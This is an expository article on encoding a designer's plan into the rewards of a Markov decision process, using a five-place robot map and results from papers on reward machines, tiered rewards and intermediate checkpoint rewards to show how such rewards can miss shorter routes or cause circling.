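# Writing a plan into the rewards of a Markov decision process, and the objection to doing so

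## Markov decision processes, goals and plans

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of a series of choices. At each step an agent (a robot, a program, a player) takes an action, its situation, or state, changes, and it receives a numerical reward. A solver is any procedure that looks for the way of acting that earns the most reward over time. A designer who already knows a route to the goal can therefore make the solver return that route by rewarding the states along it. Some researchers have automated this practice. *Maximally Permissive Reward Machines* (2024) reports that Illanes and colleagues used planning software to work out a plan from a high-level description of a task. They then turned the plan into a "reward machine", a small automaton that issues reward as the agent completes the steps. The objection is that such a reward function states part of the solution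 instead of the problem, so that it no longer records what the designer wanted and a high score shows only that the solver has reproduced the plan.

### The model

A robot moves between five places on a map: S, where it starts, A, B, C, and the goal G, where the episode ends. It can move in both directions between S and A, A and B, and S and C. It can also move from B or C to G, but cannot leave G. The designer's objective, meaning what the designer wants whether or not anyone has written it down, is for the robot to reach G, preferably soon. The designer knows the route S, A, B, G, which takes three moves, but has not noticed the route S, C, G, which takes two.

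*Expectation Alignment* (2024), a paper on faulty reward functions, gives the usual definition of an MDP, which has six parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function, a reward function, a discount factor and a start state. To turn the map into an MDP, we let the states be the five places and the actions be the moves. The transition function T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′. Every such probability is 0 or 1 here, since a move always succeeds.

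The word "Markov" means that what happens next may depend only on the present state and the action. This restriction covers rewards as well as movements. If the designer wanted to reward the robot at B only when it had come through S, the state "at B" would not contain enough information, and the designer would have to include the robot's past in the state.

The reward function r(s, a, s′) attaches a number to each transition. The return is the sum of these numbers along a course of behaviour, with later ones counting for less:

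return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and on this map it is 0.9. A reward of 10 adds 10 to the return if it arrives on the first move and 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 if it arrives on the third. When outcomes are random, the solver maximises the expected return, which is the average over the possible outcomes.

It is a substantial assumption that a single number per step could be enough to express a purpose. Sutton and Barto (2018) call this the reward hypothesis in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook. They propose that whatever we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of such a signal. The hypothesis is only that some suitable reward exists, so a particular designer may still have failed to write it.

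The discount factor can change which behaviour is best. For example, an agent might have to choose repeatedly between two loops of two steps each. The left loop gives a reward of 1 and then 0, and the right loop gives 0 and then 2. The left loop has the higher return when the discount factor is below 0.5, and the right loop does when it is above 0.5. In *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox therefore distinguishes two discount factors. The first is part of the problem and determines how to calculate the return when comparing policies. The second is a setting in the learning algorithm, which practitioners often lower to make learning more stable. The 0.9 on the robot's map is the first kind.

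### Plans and policies

A plan is one particular sequence of actions or states from the start to the goal. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state, including states the robot may never enter. *Rewarding Behaviors*, a paper on planning with MDPs, presents the policy as the more flexible replacement for the classical plan. (Policies may also choose at random, with fixed probabilities, but none of what follows needs that.)

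The map has four states with two moves in each, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 policies that always make the same choice in the same state. Six of them take the robot from S to G, and under the other ten it goes back and forth forever. The designer's plan fixes the choices at S, A and B and leaves C open, so two of the 16 policies contain it.

The gap at C makes no difference as long as every move succeeds. But suppose the move from A to B fails one time in five and returns the robot to S, and that reaching G gives a reward of 10. A robot that follows the plan as a fixed list of actions cannot continue after a failure, because the next action is "move to G" and that move is not available from S. It reaches the goal with probability 0.8, so its expected return is 0.8 × 8.1 = 6.48.

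A policy with the same three choices does better, because at S it has the robot set out again. Write x for its expected return from A. Four times in five the robot gets to B, where the next move pays 10. One time in five it is back at S, a move away from A. So

x = 0.9 × (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0.9x),

which gives x ≈ 8.59, and from S an expected return of 0.9x ≈ 7.73.

This repair works only because the failure leaves the robot in a state that the plan covers. If something pushes the robot to C instead, the plan specifies no action. The robot could go back and rejoin the plan, reaching G through S, A and B in four moves, which is worth 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29 from C. Moving straight to G is worth 10. Recognizing that the direct move is better requires knowing that the aim is to reach G, and so does planning afresh from C. The sequence S, A, B, G does not supply this knowledge, because nothing in it marks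 G as the goal and A and B as stops on the way.

### Two ways to reward only the goal

A goal-only reward depends only on whether, or how soon, the agent reaches the goal. Two versions are common. One charges the agent 1 for every step until it arrives, so each reward is −1. The other pays a single amount R on arrival and nothing before. (A reward for anything along the chosen route is a plan reward, and a different matter.)

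The return measures different things depending on the version and the discounting. The table shows the four combinations for the designer's plan, the shorter route, and a robot that shuttles between S and A and never arrives.

| Behaviour | −1 per step, no discount | −1 per step, γ = 0.9 | R at the goal, no discount | R at the goal, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S, A, B, G | −3 | −2.71 | R | 0.81R |
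| S, C, G | −2 | −1.9 | R | 0.9R |
| S, A, S, A, … | −∞ | −10 | 0 | 0 |

Knox points out that with a reward of −1 per step and no discounting, the return is minus the time to the goal, and the expected return is minus the average time. This is easy to interpret, as is a reward of 1 for winning a game, where the expected return is the probability of winning.

An undiscounted reward, however, ignores how quickly the robot arrives, which the designer cares about. Both routes earn R, and so would a route with a thousand detours. In an exercise by Sutton and Barto, a designer gives a maze-running robot +1 for escaping and 0 otherwise, adds up the rewards without discounting, and finds that the robot stops improving, since a fast escape earns no more than a slow one. Discounting gives the robot a reason to hurry, because each extra move multiplies the reward for arriving by 0.9.

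The step charge and the discounted payment agree about the two routes on the map, but they can disagree when travel times are uncertain. For example, one route might always take three moves, while another takes either one or five with equal probability. Both average three moves, so the undiscounted step charge gives −3 for each. The discounted payment gives 0.81R for the steady route and (1 + 0.6561)R / 2 ≈ 0.83R for the gamble, so it favors the gamble. A designer who cares about average arrival time would not want that preference and might well not notice having expressed it. Knox recommends leaving discounting out of the definition of any task that ends, partly because people do not evaluate outcomes that way.

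Without a discount, the sum of rewards may not be finite, as the bottom row of the table shows. Younes describes a planning competition that scored entries by expected total reward, where the organisers had to restrict the problems so that the best policy's total stayed bounded. PPDDL, the language they wrote the problems in, could not express a discount factor, so a problem's encoding did not specify how to add up its rewards. Total reward is usually used for problems with a goal, and discounted reward for those about an ongoing process, such as delivering coffee.

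The sign of the step reward matters too. Adding a constant to every reward can change which policies are best when some courses of behaviour last longer than others, although multiplying every reward by a positive number never does. Adding 2 to every step reward, for example, changes it from −1 to +1, so the robot gets reward for staying out of G. With γ = 0.9, the shorter route then has a discounted return of 1.9, and shuttling between S and A forever has a return of 10.

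Rewarding only the goal and penalising each action also differ in practice for a learner that must discover the map by moving about. If every reward is zero until the goal, and the learner's estimates all start at zero, then it has no basis for preferring one move to another before it first arrives. With a penalty for each action, the estimates for moves it has tried fall below those for moves it has not, which leads it to explore. Koenig and Simmons, in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, proved that the difference can be large. Problems of this kind that had looked intractable for such learners became tractable once the reward penalised each action, or once the learner started from different initial estimates. A designer can therefore help a learner find a distant goal without specifying a route.

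### What the solver finds

Give the robot a payment of R for entering G, with R positive, zero reward for every other move, and γ = 0.9. A solver can now find the best policy through the value of each state. The value of a state under a policy is the expected return from that state onward when the agent follows the policy. Under the best policy, the value of a state equals the expected return of the best action available there, which gives one equation per state:

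v(s) = max over a of Σ T(s, a, s′) × [r(s, a, s′) + γv(s′)],

where the sum runs over the states s′ that might come next. This is the Bellman optimality equation. Value iteration solves it by guesswork and correction. Start with any values, say zero everywhere, put them into the right-hand side, and take the results as the new values. One pass through all the states is a sweep. The value of G stays at zero throughout, because the episode is over and no more reward can come.

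In the first sweep, the solver compares two moves at B. Going back to A yields 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0, and going on to G yields R + 0.9 × 0 = R, so the new value of B is R. The same comparison at C also gives R. At S and A neither move pays anything and both lead to states whose old value was zero, so these two stay at zero. Further sweeps carry the payment backwards over the map:

| State | Start | Sweep 1 | Sweep 2 | Sweep 3 | Best move |
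|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0 | 0 | 0.9R | 0.9R | to C |
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.9R | 0.9R | to B |
| B | 0 | R | R | R | to G |
| C | 0 | R | R | R | to G |

The third sweep changes nothing, so the solver can stop and read off, for each state, the move that attained the maximum. (A solver that overwrites values as it goes, and takes B and C before A and S, needs only one sweep to get there.)

Sutton and Barto name three conditions for solving the Bellman equation exactly: accurate knowledge of the transition probabilities, enough computing power, and states that satisfy the Markov restriction. Real problems rarely meet all three. Backgammon meets the first and third, but it has about 10²⁰ states, and they estimate that solving it would take the fastest computers thousands of years. Most solvers in use therefore approximate, and many learn from experience without a map. With only five states,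 an exact solution is feasible, so the solver's result depends on the reward function and the map, not on approximation error.

At S the robot can move to A, worth 0.9 × 0.9R = 0.81R, or to C, worth 0.9R. C is worth 0.09R more, so the solver sends the robot through C for every positive R. The solver's policy matches the designer's plan at A and B, so the plan's only mistake is its first move. The designer put nothing about A, B or C into the reward. The route through C follows from the map, and the designer can find it by reading the policy.

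## Ways to turn a plan into rewards

If the reward function rewards only reaching the goal, the solver sends the robot through C. A designer who wants the route S, A, B, G instead has to write that route into the rewards. There are four common ways to do this, and they differ in what the designer has to supply and in how much of the robot's behaviour they fix in advance.

### Paying for the planned action

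The most direct way is to take a complete policy π and pay the robot at each step for doing what π prescribes:

r(s, a) = 1 if a = π(s), and 0 otherwise.

This makes any deterministic policy π optimal. The reward at each step is at most 1, so no return can exceed 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9. A robot that follows π gets 1 at every step, so its return equals this maximum. A robot that departs from π in a state it visits misses at least one reward of 1, so its return is lower.

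The proof assumes that the robot keeps acting forever, but on the map the episode ends at G. Following the plan gives a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. A robot that follows the plan to B and then keeps stepping back to A and returning to B gets a return of about 5.74. The designer can fix this by subtracting 1 from every reward, so that the planned action has a reward of 0 and any other action has a reward of −1. No return can then exceed 0, and π gets exactly 0 whether or not the episode ends.

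*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) uses the version with 0 and −1 to prove a more general result. The designer may permit several actions in a state instead of one, and the optimal policies are then exactly those that take only permitted actions. This result covers the designer's plan, which has a gap at C. If the designer permits one action each at S, A and B, and both actions at C, the two policies that contain the plan are optimal and the other 14 are not.

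The designer needs only a policy to write this reward, because the formula does not include G or the transition probabilities. But the designer also commits to every action in the policy, good or bad. If someone locks the door between B and G, a robot at B maximizes this reward by trying the locked door forever.

Ten of the 16 policies on the map never take the robot to G, and the same formula makes any of them optimal, including one that shuttles between S and A. A reward of 0 for everything makes all 16 optimal. Every deterministic policy is therefore optimal under some reward function, so this fact about a policy is no evidence that it solves a problem anyone has stated.

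### Paying for places on the route

The designer can also reward the robot for where it goes and leave the actions open:

r(s, a, s′) = 1 if s′ is A, B or G, and 0 otherwise.

This method requires only a list of places. The list includes no instructions for a robot that ends up at C, but the robot can work out its own way back to a rewarded place. The plan again has a return of 2.71, while the route S, C, G has a return of 0.9 because only its last move earns a reward. The designer wanted the robot at A and B only because they lead to G, but the reward function commits the designer to valuing all three places equally.

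A list of places also doesn't specify how often the robot should visit them, so a robot that walks back and forth between A and B gets a reward of 1 at every step. Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove discuss this ambiguity in *Rewarding Behaviors*. If a designer attaches a reward to a condition, the agent gets the reward in every state where the condition holds, which encourages it to keep the condition true. This works for keeping a room warm, but if the designer only wants the condition to become true once, the reward has to be limited to the first state where it holds, and whether a state is the first depends on the states before it.

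The past matters for another reason if a route visits the same place twice. Suppose the robot has to pick up a parcel at A and carry it through C, so its route is S, A, S, C, G. At S, the robot should go to A the first time and to C the second. No policy over the five places can produce this route, because such a policy gives the same action every time the robot is at S.

### Paying for each checkpoint once, in order

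A checkpoint is an intermediate state of the plan with a reward of its own. Number the checkpoints c₁, c₂ and so on, and let k be how many of them the robot has reached so far. Then

r = 1 if s′ = cₖ₊₁, and 0 otherwise,

and k goes up by 1 each time the robot collects. On the map c₁ is A and c₂ is B, and the designer adds a payment for G. Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani (2020), in *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, list the repeated collection of reward for a finished sub-goal among the difficulties of writing such rewards by hand. Here the counter k prevents it.

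Moving from A to B earns a reward of 1 the first time and 0 the second, even though the robot's position, action and next position are the same both times. The reward depends on history, so the state has to include the counter k as well as the position.

Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove automated this enlargement. The designer writes each reward as a formula about the past, such as "the robot is at B now and was not at B at any earlier step". For each formula, their algorithm works out what must have held one step earlier for the formula to hold now, and attaches the relevant conditions to the states as labels. The result is an ordinary MDP with more states, and they prove that an optimal policy for it is also optimal for the original problem. The number of added states depends on the formula. Recording whether the robot has ever been at B takes one yes-or-no label, but a reward that depends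 on whether some condition held exactly n steps ago requires a record of the last n steps, which can mean 2ⁿ different labels.

For the robot, each enlarged state is a pair of a place and a record of checkpoints:

| Checkpoints done | Where the robot can be | Checkpoint move that pays |
|---|---|---|
| None | S, C, G | S to A |
| A | S, A, C, G | A to B |
| A and B | S, A, B, C, G | None |

This gives 12 reachable states instead of five. The robot has a choice in nine of them, so there are 2⁹ = 512 deterministic policies instead of 16. In some of these, the robot goes to A the first time it leaves S and to C the second time, as the parcel route requires.

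In *Reward Machines*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) have the designer write the memory directly as an automaton. A reward machine has a finite set of internal states, including a starting state. One rule determines how events in the environment move the machine between internal states, and a second rule determines the reward. For the robot, the internal states are the three rows of the table and the events are "at A" and "at B". In the paper's own example, a robot has to deliver coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations. The machine stays in its first state until the robot has the coffee, and in its second state it gives a reward of 1 when the robot gets to the office. Stepping on a decoration ends the episode with no reward.

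A machine with a single internal state can represent any ordinary reward function. Extra internal states let the reward depend on sequences, loops and conditions in the past. A finite machine cannot count without limit, so it cannot make the reward depend on exactly how many times the robot has been at S.

### Required orders and planned orders

In the coffee example, the order is part of what the designer wants, because a visit to the office without coffee is useless. On the robot's map, the order A, B, G is just one way to reach G. Both designers would draw the same kind of automaton, a chain of states with a reward at the end.

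In Spectrl, a language designed by Jothimurugan and colleagues, the same notation can describe steps that the task requires or just one way of doing it. A user can write "reach q; reach p", and a compiler turns this into an automaton and a reward function. In one of their examples, a quadcopter flies to q, takes a photograph and returns to its owner at p, so going to q is part of the task. They also recommend the language for giving a warehouse robot waypoints along the path it should take, which is easier than driving the robot by hand to demonstrate. These waypoints describe a route, and another route might do just as well. A person who reads only the automaton cannot tell whether the user meant q as part of the task or as a waypoint.

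When a machine is generated automatically, there is at least a record of where it came from. In *Symbolic Planning and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Illanes, Yan and colleagues use a planner to generate machines that give the agent a reward of 1 at the end of the plan and nothing before. They say openly that the machine describes both the task and how to do it. On the robot's map, such a machine would give no reward for S, C, G, even though the robot would be at the goal. They accept this because it speeds up learning. When they also used the plan to restrict which ready-made skills the agent could choose, it learned new tasks in very few steps. Learners without the restriction needed up to ten times as many steps to match even a crude baseline that executed one plan rigidly.

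*Maximally Permissive Reward Machines* measures how much worse an agent can do when its rewards are based on a single plan. In its test environment, a simplified version of the game Minecraft, an agent can build a bridge from wood and iron in a factory, or from wood and grass in a toolshed. A sequential plan might prescribe wood, then grass, then the toolshed. A partial-order plan leaves open whether wood or grass comes first, and the set of all partial-order plans also leaves open which bridge to build. The paper proves that the best policy under a reward machine built from the whole set is at least as good as the best under one built from any single partial-order plan, which is at least as good as the best under one built from any of that plan's sequences.

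The experiments are consistent with the proof. In one, the agent had to obtain gold or a gem. An agent trained with all the plans finished in 60 steps, and one trained with the rope-bridge plan finished in 63. An agent trained with the iron-bridge plan had still not completed the task after ten million training steps. Agents learned more slowly from the permissive machine, so a designer who wants quick results has some reason to prefer the single plan.

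According to the same work, if the planner's description includes the events that a fastest solution goes through, then the best policy under the permissive machine is also a fastest way to the goal. In the robot example, a planner with the whole map would find both S, A, B, G and S, C, G, and the machine would accept both routes. A planner whose description leaves out C would find only the route the designer already had, and the machine would accept only routes through A and B.

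### Paying for closeness to a reference trajectory

A checkpoint pays in full or not at all. In motion tracking, where a simulated character learns to imitate a recorded movement, designers use a reward that falls off gradually with distance:

rₜ = exp(−α × d(sₜ, ŝₜ)²).

Here ŝₜ is where the reference is at time t, d is the distance between the two, and α sets how quickly the reward drops. *DeepMimic* (2018) introduced a well-known reward of this kind, which compares the character's pose, joint velocities, hand and foot positions, and centre of mass with those of the reference. *Residual Force Control for Agile Human Behavior Imitation and Extended Motion Synthesis* (2020) gives these four terms weights of 0.3, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.1.

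On the map, let the reference be at A after one move, at B after two and at G after three, with no rewards after that. Let α = 1, with distance measured in moves. Following the plan gives a reward of 1 at every step, for a return of 2.71. On the route S, C, G, the robot is two moves from the reference after its first step, for a reward of e⁻⁴ ≈ 0.02, and one move away after its second, for a reward of e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37. Its return is about 0.35, although it reaches the goal one step sooner than under the plan.

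This construction needs the most information, because the designer has to specify a position for every moment and a way to measure distance. The state also has to include the time, since the reward for being at B is 1 after two moves and less after three. The designer therefore commits to a timetable as well as a route. If the move from A to B fails and the robot is back at S, it is two moves behind the reference. Even if it sets out again immediately, the rewards stop before it arrives.

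*MimicKit* (2025), a software library that includes the DeepMimic method, recommends that method for replicating a movement precisely, but warns that the resulting policies are often inflexible and adapt poorly to new tasks. That may be acceptable to an animator who only wants a character that moves like the recording. Closeness to the reference is then the objective itself, and there is no separate goal for it to obscure. When there is a separate goal, DeepMimic adds a task reward as a second term with its own weight. This keeps the goal explicit in the formula, and the two weights determine how far the character can depart from the reference to achieve it.

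### Which tasks a reward can express

All four constructions start from behaviour that the designer has already chosen. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied to what extent rewards can express such behaviour when they depend only on the current transition (Markov rewards). They imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and must convey it to a learner, Bob, through rewards. They separate choosing the task from expressing it, and use reward only to express it. They don't consider rewards used as "bread crumbs" to help a learner find a good policy sooner.

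Naming a goal or a best policy leaves most behaviour unranked. In a grid with a goal and a fire, "reach the goal quickly" does not settle whether walking into the fire is worse than standing still. Abel and colleagues therefore consider three richer notions of a task:

- A set of acceptable policies, all of which must be optimal, while every other policy is worse.
- A partial ordering of policies, in which Alice might call some great, some good and some bad, and leave others uncompared.
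- A partial ordering of trajectories of a fixed length, which can express a preference about how Bob reaches a goal.

For each notion, they found tasks that no Markov reward can express. One example has two states, left and right, and two actions, 1 and 2. The task is to use each action in exactly one state. Suppose the robot acts on the left and then on the right. Let x₁ and x₂ be the rewards for the two actions on the left, and y₁ and y₂ the rewards on the right. The acceptable returns are x₁ + γy₂ and x₂ + γy₁, and the unacceptable ones are x₁ + γy₁ and x₂ + γy₂. Each pair adds up to x₁ + x₂ + γ(y₁ + y₂), so the two acceptable returns cannot both be higher than the two unacceptable ones.

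Memory removes the obstacle, as it did for the checkpoints. If the state on the right includes the action that the robot took on the left, the designer can give a reward of 1 for taking the other action. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) describes the limit as applying to rewards that are Markov with respect to the same states. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives an ordering of policies that reward machines can produce but Markov rewards cannot. The designer can also use several reward signals at once. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that, for any set of deterministic policies, some reward of this kind can single out that set.

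Other tasks are inexpressible for a duller reason. Suppose the designer accepts the plan only in combination with the move from C to G. A robot that follows the plan never visits C, so its return from S is the same whatever the policy prescribes there. No reward can make one of the two policies better than the other from S. (This does not contradict the earlier proof, which makes a chosen policy optimal without making it the only optimal one from a given start.)

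Abel and colleagues also supply algorithms that construct rewards. Each takes an environment (an MDP without its reward function) and a task of one of the three kinds, and returns either a reward function that expresses the task or a symbol for "none exists". For a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm first calculates how often each policy visits each state, with later visits discounted. A policy's return is then a sum of the unknown rewards weighted by these visits, so "this policy is better than that one" becomes a linear inequality. The algorithm only needs to compare the acceptable policies with those that differ from one of them in a single state. Linear programming, a standard method for such systems, then finds suitable rewards or establishes that there are none. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)* suggests using a negative answer as a sign that the state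 leaves out something the task depends on.

Abel and colleagues tried one of these rewards on a small grid with a goal and a fire, where the agent's moves sometimes slipped sideways. The acceptable set contained two policies that were extremely cautious near the fire. A standard learning algorithm found one of these policies much faster with the constructed reward than with the usual +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire. They expected this, given how much knowledge the set of acceptable policies already contained.

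The constructed reward also depends on the environment. They prove that a task can be expressible in each of several environments even though no single reward function expresses it in all of them, so Alice may need to know exactly which environment Bob will act in.

She also needs to know which policies to list. Six of the 16 policies on the robot's map reach G, and a suitable reward exists for that set of six. But if she had not noticed the route through C, she would list only the two that contain the plan. The algorithm would then return a reward function that makes the four policies through C worse than those two. She could not detect the omission from the output, because the algorithm is not given the goal.

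## What a solver does with those rewards

A designer who rewards places along a route still has to decide how large a reward to give for reaching the goal. Suppose the robot gets 1 each time it enters A or B, R when it enters G, and nothing for entering S or C, with γ = 0.9 as before. The designer expects the plan S, A, B, G, but whether the solver returns that plan depends on R.

### Three behaviours and two thresholds

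The plan pays 1, then 1, then R, so its return is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81R = 1.9 + 0.81R. A robot that goes to A and then moves back and forth between A and B forever gets 1 at every step, which adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The route S, C, G pays only on its last move and returns 0.9R. (Shuttling between S and A pays on every other move and returns about 5.26, so it is never the best choice.)

The plan beats circling when 1.9 + 0.81R > 10, which means R must be above 10. The shorter route beats the plan when 0.09R > 1.9, which means R must be above about 21.1.

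| R | Plan | Circling between A and B | Shorter route | What the solver returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.95 | 10 | 4.5 | Circling |
| 15 | 14.05 | 10 | 13.5 | The plan |
| 30 | 26.2 | 10 | 27 | The shorter route |

With R = 5, the solver's policy doesn't take the robot to G from any state. Even at C, one move from the goal, entering G is worth 5, while going back to S to join the circling is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. With R = 15, the robot does what the designer intended, so the designer has no obvious reason to look further. Only R = 30 makes the robot take the route the designer would have preferred all along.

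Only the ratio between the two rewards affects the choice of route, so if A and B gave a reward of 2 each, both thresholds would double. The thresholds also depend on the discount factor. With the original rewards, circling stops being optimal at R = 1/(1 − γ), and the shorter route takes over at R = (1 + γ)/(γ(1 − γ)). With γ = 0.99 these come to 100 and about 201. A designer who raises the discount factor to make a distant goal count for more also makes circling more attractive, and here has to raise R about tenfold to compensate.

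In *Tiered Reward*, Zhou, Sundara Raman and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of the first threshold. They sort states into goals, obstacles and background, with one reward for each kind, and an episode ends at a goal or an obstacle. The goal reward has to exceed the background reward divided by 1 − γ, and the obstacle reward has to be below that number. The best policy is then Pareto-optimal, meaning here that no other policy reaches goals sooner or obstacles later without doing worse in some other respect. Putting the three rewards in the intuitive order does not guarantee this. They drew 1,000 random reward functions for a small grid with a goal and a lava pit, always with lava lowest and the goal highest, and 90.5% of them led to policies that were not Pareto-optimal.

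Their condition also explains the gap between the thresholds of 10 and 21.1 on the robot's map. If the designer also gave a reward of 1 for entering S and C, the shorter route would return 1 + 0.9R, which would be more than either circling or the plan once R exceeded 10. The plan has the highest return between the two thresholds only because the rewards for entering A and B are larger than the reward for entering C.

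### More computation can make the robot worse

The table gives the behaviour that a solver settles on when it finishes. Value iteration passes through other behaviours on the way. With R = 5 and all values starting at zero, these are the moves that attain the maximum in each sweep:

| Sweep | At S | At A | At B | At C | A robot starting at S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | to A | to B | to G | to G | follows the plan |
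| 2 | to C | to B | to G | to G | takes the shorter route |
| 3 | to A | to B | to A | to G | circles |
| 4 and later | to A | to B | to A | to S | circles |

In the first sweep, the solver counts only the next reward, so at S it chooses the move to A, which earns 1. In the second, it counts the next two rewards, so the 5 for entering G from C makes the move from S to C worth 4.5, against 1.9 for the move to A. In the third, a robot at B can go back to A, return to B and then enter G, for 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 × 5 = 5.95, which is more than the 5 for entering G at once. The same comparison applies each time the robot is back at B, so it never enters G.

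After two sweeps, the solver's plan takes the robot to G by the fastest route, so a designer who stopped there might conclude that the rewards were fine. But if the solver runs to the end, its plan never takes the robot to G.

### Paying once

Rewarding each checkpoint only once stops the circling, but it requires the counter from the previous section. A robot that circles now gets 1.9 and then nothing, so following the plan to G is better for every positive R. But the plan still returns 1.9 + 0.81R and the shorter route through C still returns 0.9R, so the solver still ignores the shorter route whenever R is below about 21.1. For small R, the change replaces an obvious failure with a less visible one, because the robot now reaches the goal but takes three moves instead of two.

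Zhou and colleagues prevent circling without a counter. They divide the states into tiers of increasing desirability and make every reward zero or negative. Each tier's penalty must be more than 1/(1 − γ) times that of the next more desirable tier. On the map, the designer could choose 0 for entering G, −1 for B, −11 for A, and −111 for S and C. Following the plan then returns −11.9 and circling returns about −62.6, because the penalties continue until the robot reaches G.

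In the experiments, agents learned faster with tiered rewards than with a flat penalty of 1 per step, including in three mazes that the agents saw as images. But the tiers build in the designer's opinion of each place. On the map, the shorter route returns −111, which is worse than the plan's return, and it would still be worse with any other numbers that obey the rule for these tiers.

### Closing the door between B and G

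Suppose someone locks the door between B and G, which makes the plan impossible, and the designer reruns the solver on the new map with the original, repeatable rewards. The robot can still reach G through C for a return of 0.9R, but circling between A and B still returns 10. The solver therefore produces a policy that circles whenever R is below about 11.1.

For R between 10 and 11.1, locking the door stops the robot from ever reaching the goal. With R = 10.5, for example, the plan was worth about 10.4, which is more than circling. With the door locked, the route through C is worth 9.45, which is less than circling. A goal-only reward avoids this problem because the best route from S under that reward never used the door.

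One-time checkpoints do better here. Once the robot has collected the rewards at A and B, it has only R left to gain, so it always ends at G. When R is below about 6.1, it first walks to A and B and then goes back through S and C, taking six moves to reach G instead of two. The tiered rewards do worse. The total penalty is 111 for reaching G through C and 62.6 for circling between A and B, so the robot circles. To reach the goal, it would have to pass through C, which the designer had put in the lowest tier without knowing that it led anywhere.

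### What checkpoints save

Designers keep using checkpoints despite these problems because checkpoints can save a great deal of computation. Zhai, Baek and colleagues (2021) calculated the savings in *Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning*. They assume that every move succeeds, that all rewards are positive or zero, and that all checkpoints give the same reward. Their main assumption is that checkpoints are one-way, meaning that an agent can visit each one at most once per episode. Picking up a key that the agent cannot drop meets this condition, as does reaching A for the first time. Standing at A does not, because the robot can leave and return.

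In the single-path case, every route to the goal passes through all the checkpoints in the same order. In the multi-path case, every route passes through at least a certain number of checkpoints, but different routes may use different ones.

The saving in the single-path case comes from the fact that value iteration carries a reward back by only one state per sweep. In one of their examples, a 4 × 4 grid with walls, the start is eight moves from the goal. With a reward only at the goal, the solver needs eight sweeps before the values favour any move from the start. With two checkpoints on the way, the next reward is never more than three moves away, so three sweeps are enough. The values are still far from final at that stage, but a robot that follows them goes to the first checkpoint, then the second, then the goal, by a shortest route.

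A solver that overwrites values as it goes can finish in one sweep without checkpoints, but only if it knows in advance which states lie near the goal. A learner without a map doesn't know this, so Zhai and colleagues also tested Q-learning, which estimates the value of each move from experience. In a single-path maze, all 100 agents reached the goal after 36 episodes with checkpoint rewards, compared with 10 with the goal reward alone. In a maze with three routes through locked doors, 90 of 100 agents succeeded after 40 episodes with rewards for keys and doors, compared with 3 without them.

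### Less computation or the shortest path

In the multi-path case, an agent tends to head for the nearest checkpoint, which may not be on the shortest route. Zhai and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between computation and the shortest path. In their illustration, a solver that stops after one or two sweeps sends the agent to the goal through the nearest checkpoints. With more sweeps and a suitable ratio of rewards, the solver finds the shortest path.

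The theorem by Zhai and colleagues about when an agent will go to the nearest checkpoint covers few practical cases. If h is the smallest distance between checkpoints, its usable case requires γ + γʰ ≤ 1 and a limit on the goal reward. With γ = 0.9, checkpoints must be at least 22 moves apart. As printed, the theorem also has a case for closer checkpoints, but it requires the ratio of goal reward to checkpoint reward to be above 1/(1 − γʰ) and below (1 − γ)/γ¹⁺ʰ, and no ratio satisfies both. Zhai and colleagues say that their conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and their experiments used much closer checkpoints.

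The experiment on the trade-off is more informative than the theorem. The agent was in a 9 × 9 maze with three routes to the goal, each blocked by locked doors. The shortest route took 12 steps and had the fewest doors. The agent got 2 for each key it picked up and 2 for each door it opened, once per episode, and either 10 or 1,000 for reaching the goal. These are the average numbers of steps to the goal for agents trained with Q-learning and γ = 0.9:

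| Training episodes | Goal reward 10 | Goal reward 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 350 | 22.65 | 20.88 |
| 1,550 | 23.36 | 12.95 |
| 3,150 | 24.0 | 12.23 |

Further training led the agents to the shortest route when the goal reward was 1,000, but when it was 10, their routes became slightly longer and every agent ended up taking 24 steps. The results differ because later rewards are discounted. A goal reward of 10 is worth about 3.1 on step 12 and about 0.9 on step 24, so the faster route gains only 2.2, about as much as one key. With a goal reward of 1,000, the faster route gains about 225.

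The agents in the first column had therefore learned well. All 100 reached the goal from 350 episodes onwards, and a designer who looked only at the success rate would see no difference between the two rewards.

Zhai and colleagues also give an example without the one-way assumption. The reward is 10 for reaching the goal and 100 for a checkpoint next to it. The agent can collect the checkpoint reward repeatedly by pushing against a wall, so the solver keeps it there forever. They recommend making rewards for repeatable events small compared with the goal reward, and note that the designers of a system for the video game Dota 2 did this. The reward was 5 for winning and between 2.25 and 4.5 for destroying a tower, but 0.006 for gaining gold, which a player can do repeatedly.

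### Pacman and the reward for staying alive

Zhai and colleagues compared four reward functions for Pacman, a game in which the player has to eat every food pellet in a maze before a ghost catches them. All four gave a reward of 10 for winning and −10 for losing. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 test games that the trained agents won.

| Additional rewards | After 500 episodes | After 2,500 episodes |
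|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 96.0% |
| 1 per pellet | 33.0% | 98.4% |
| 10 per pellet | 57.8% | 97.9% |
| 1 per pellet and 1 for every step survived | 1.9% | 12.9% |

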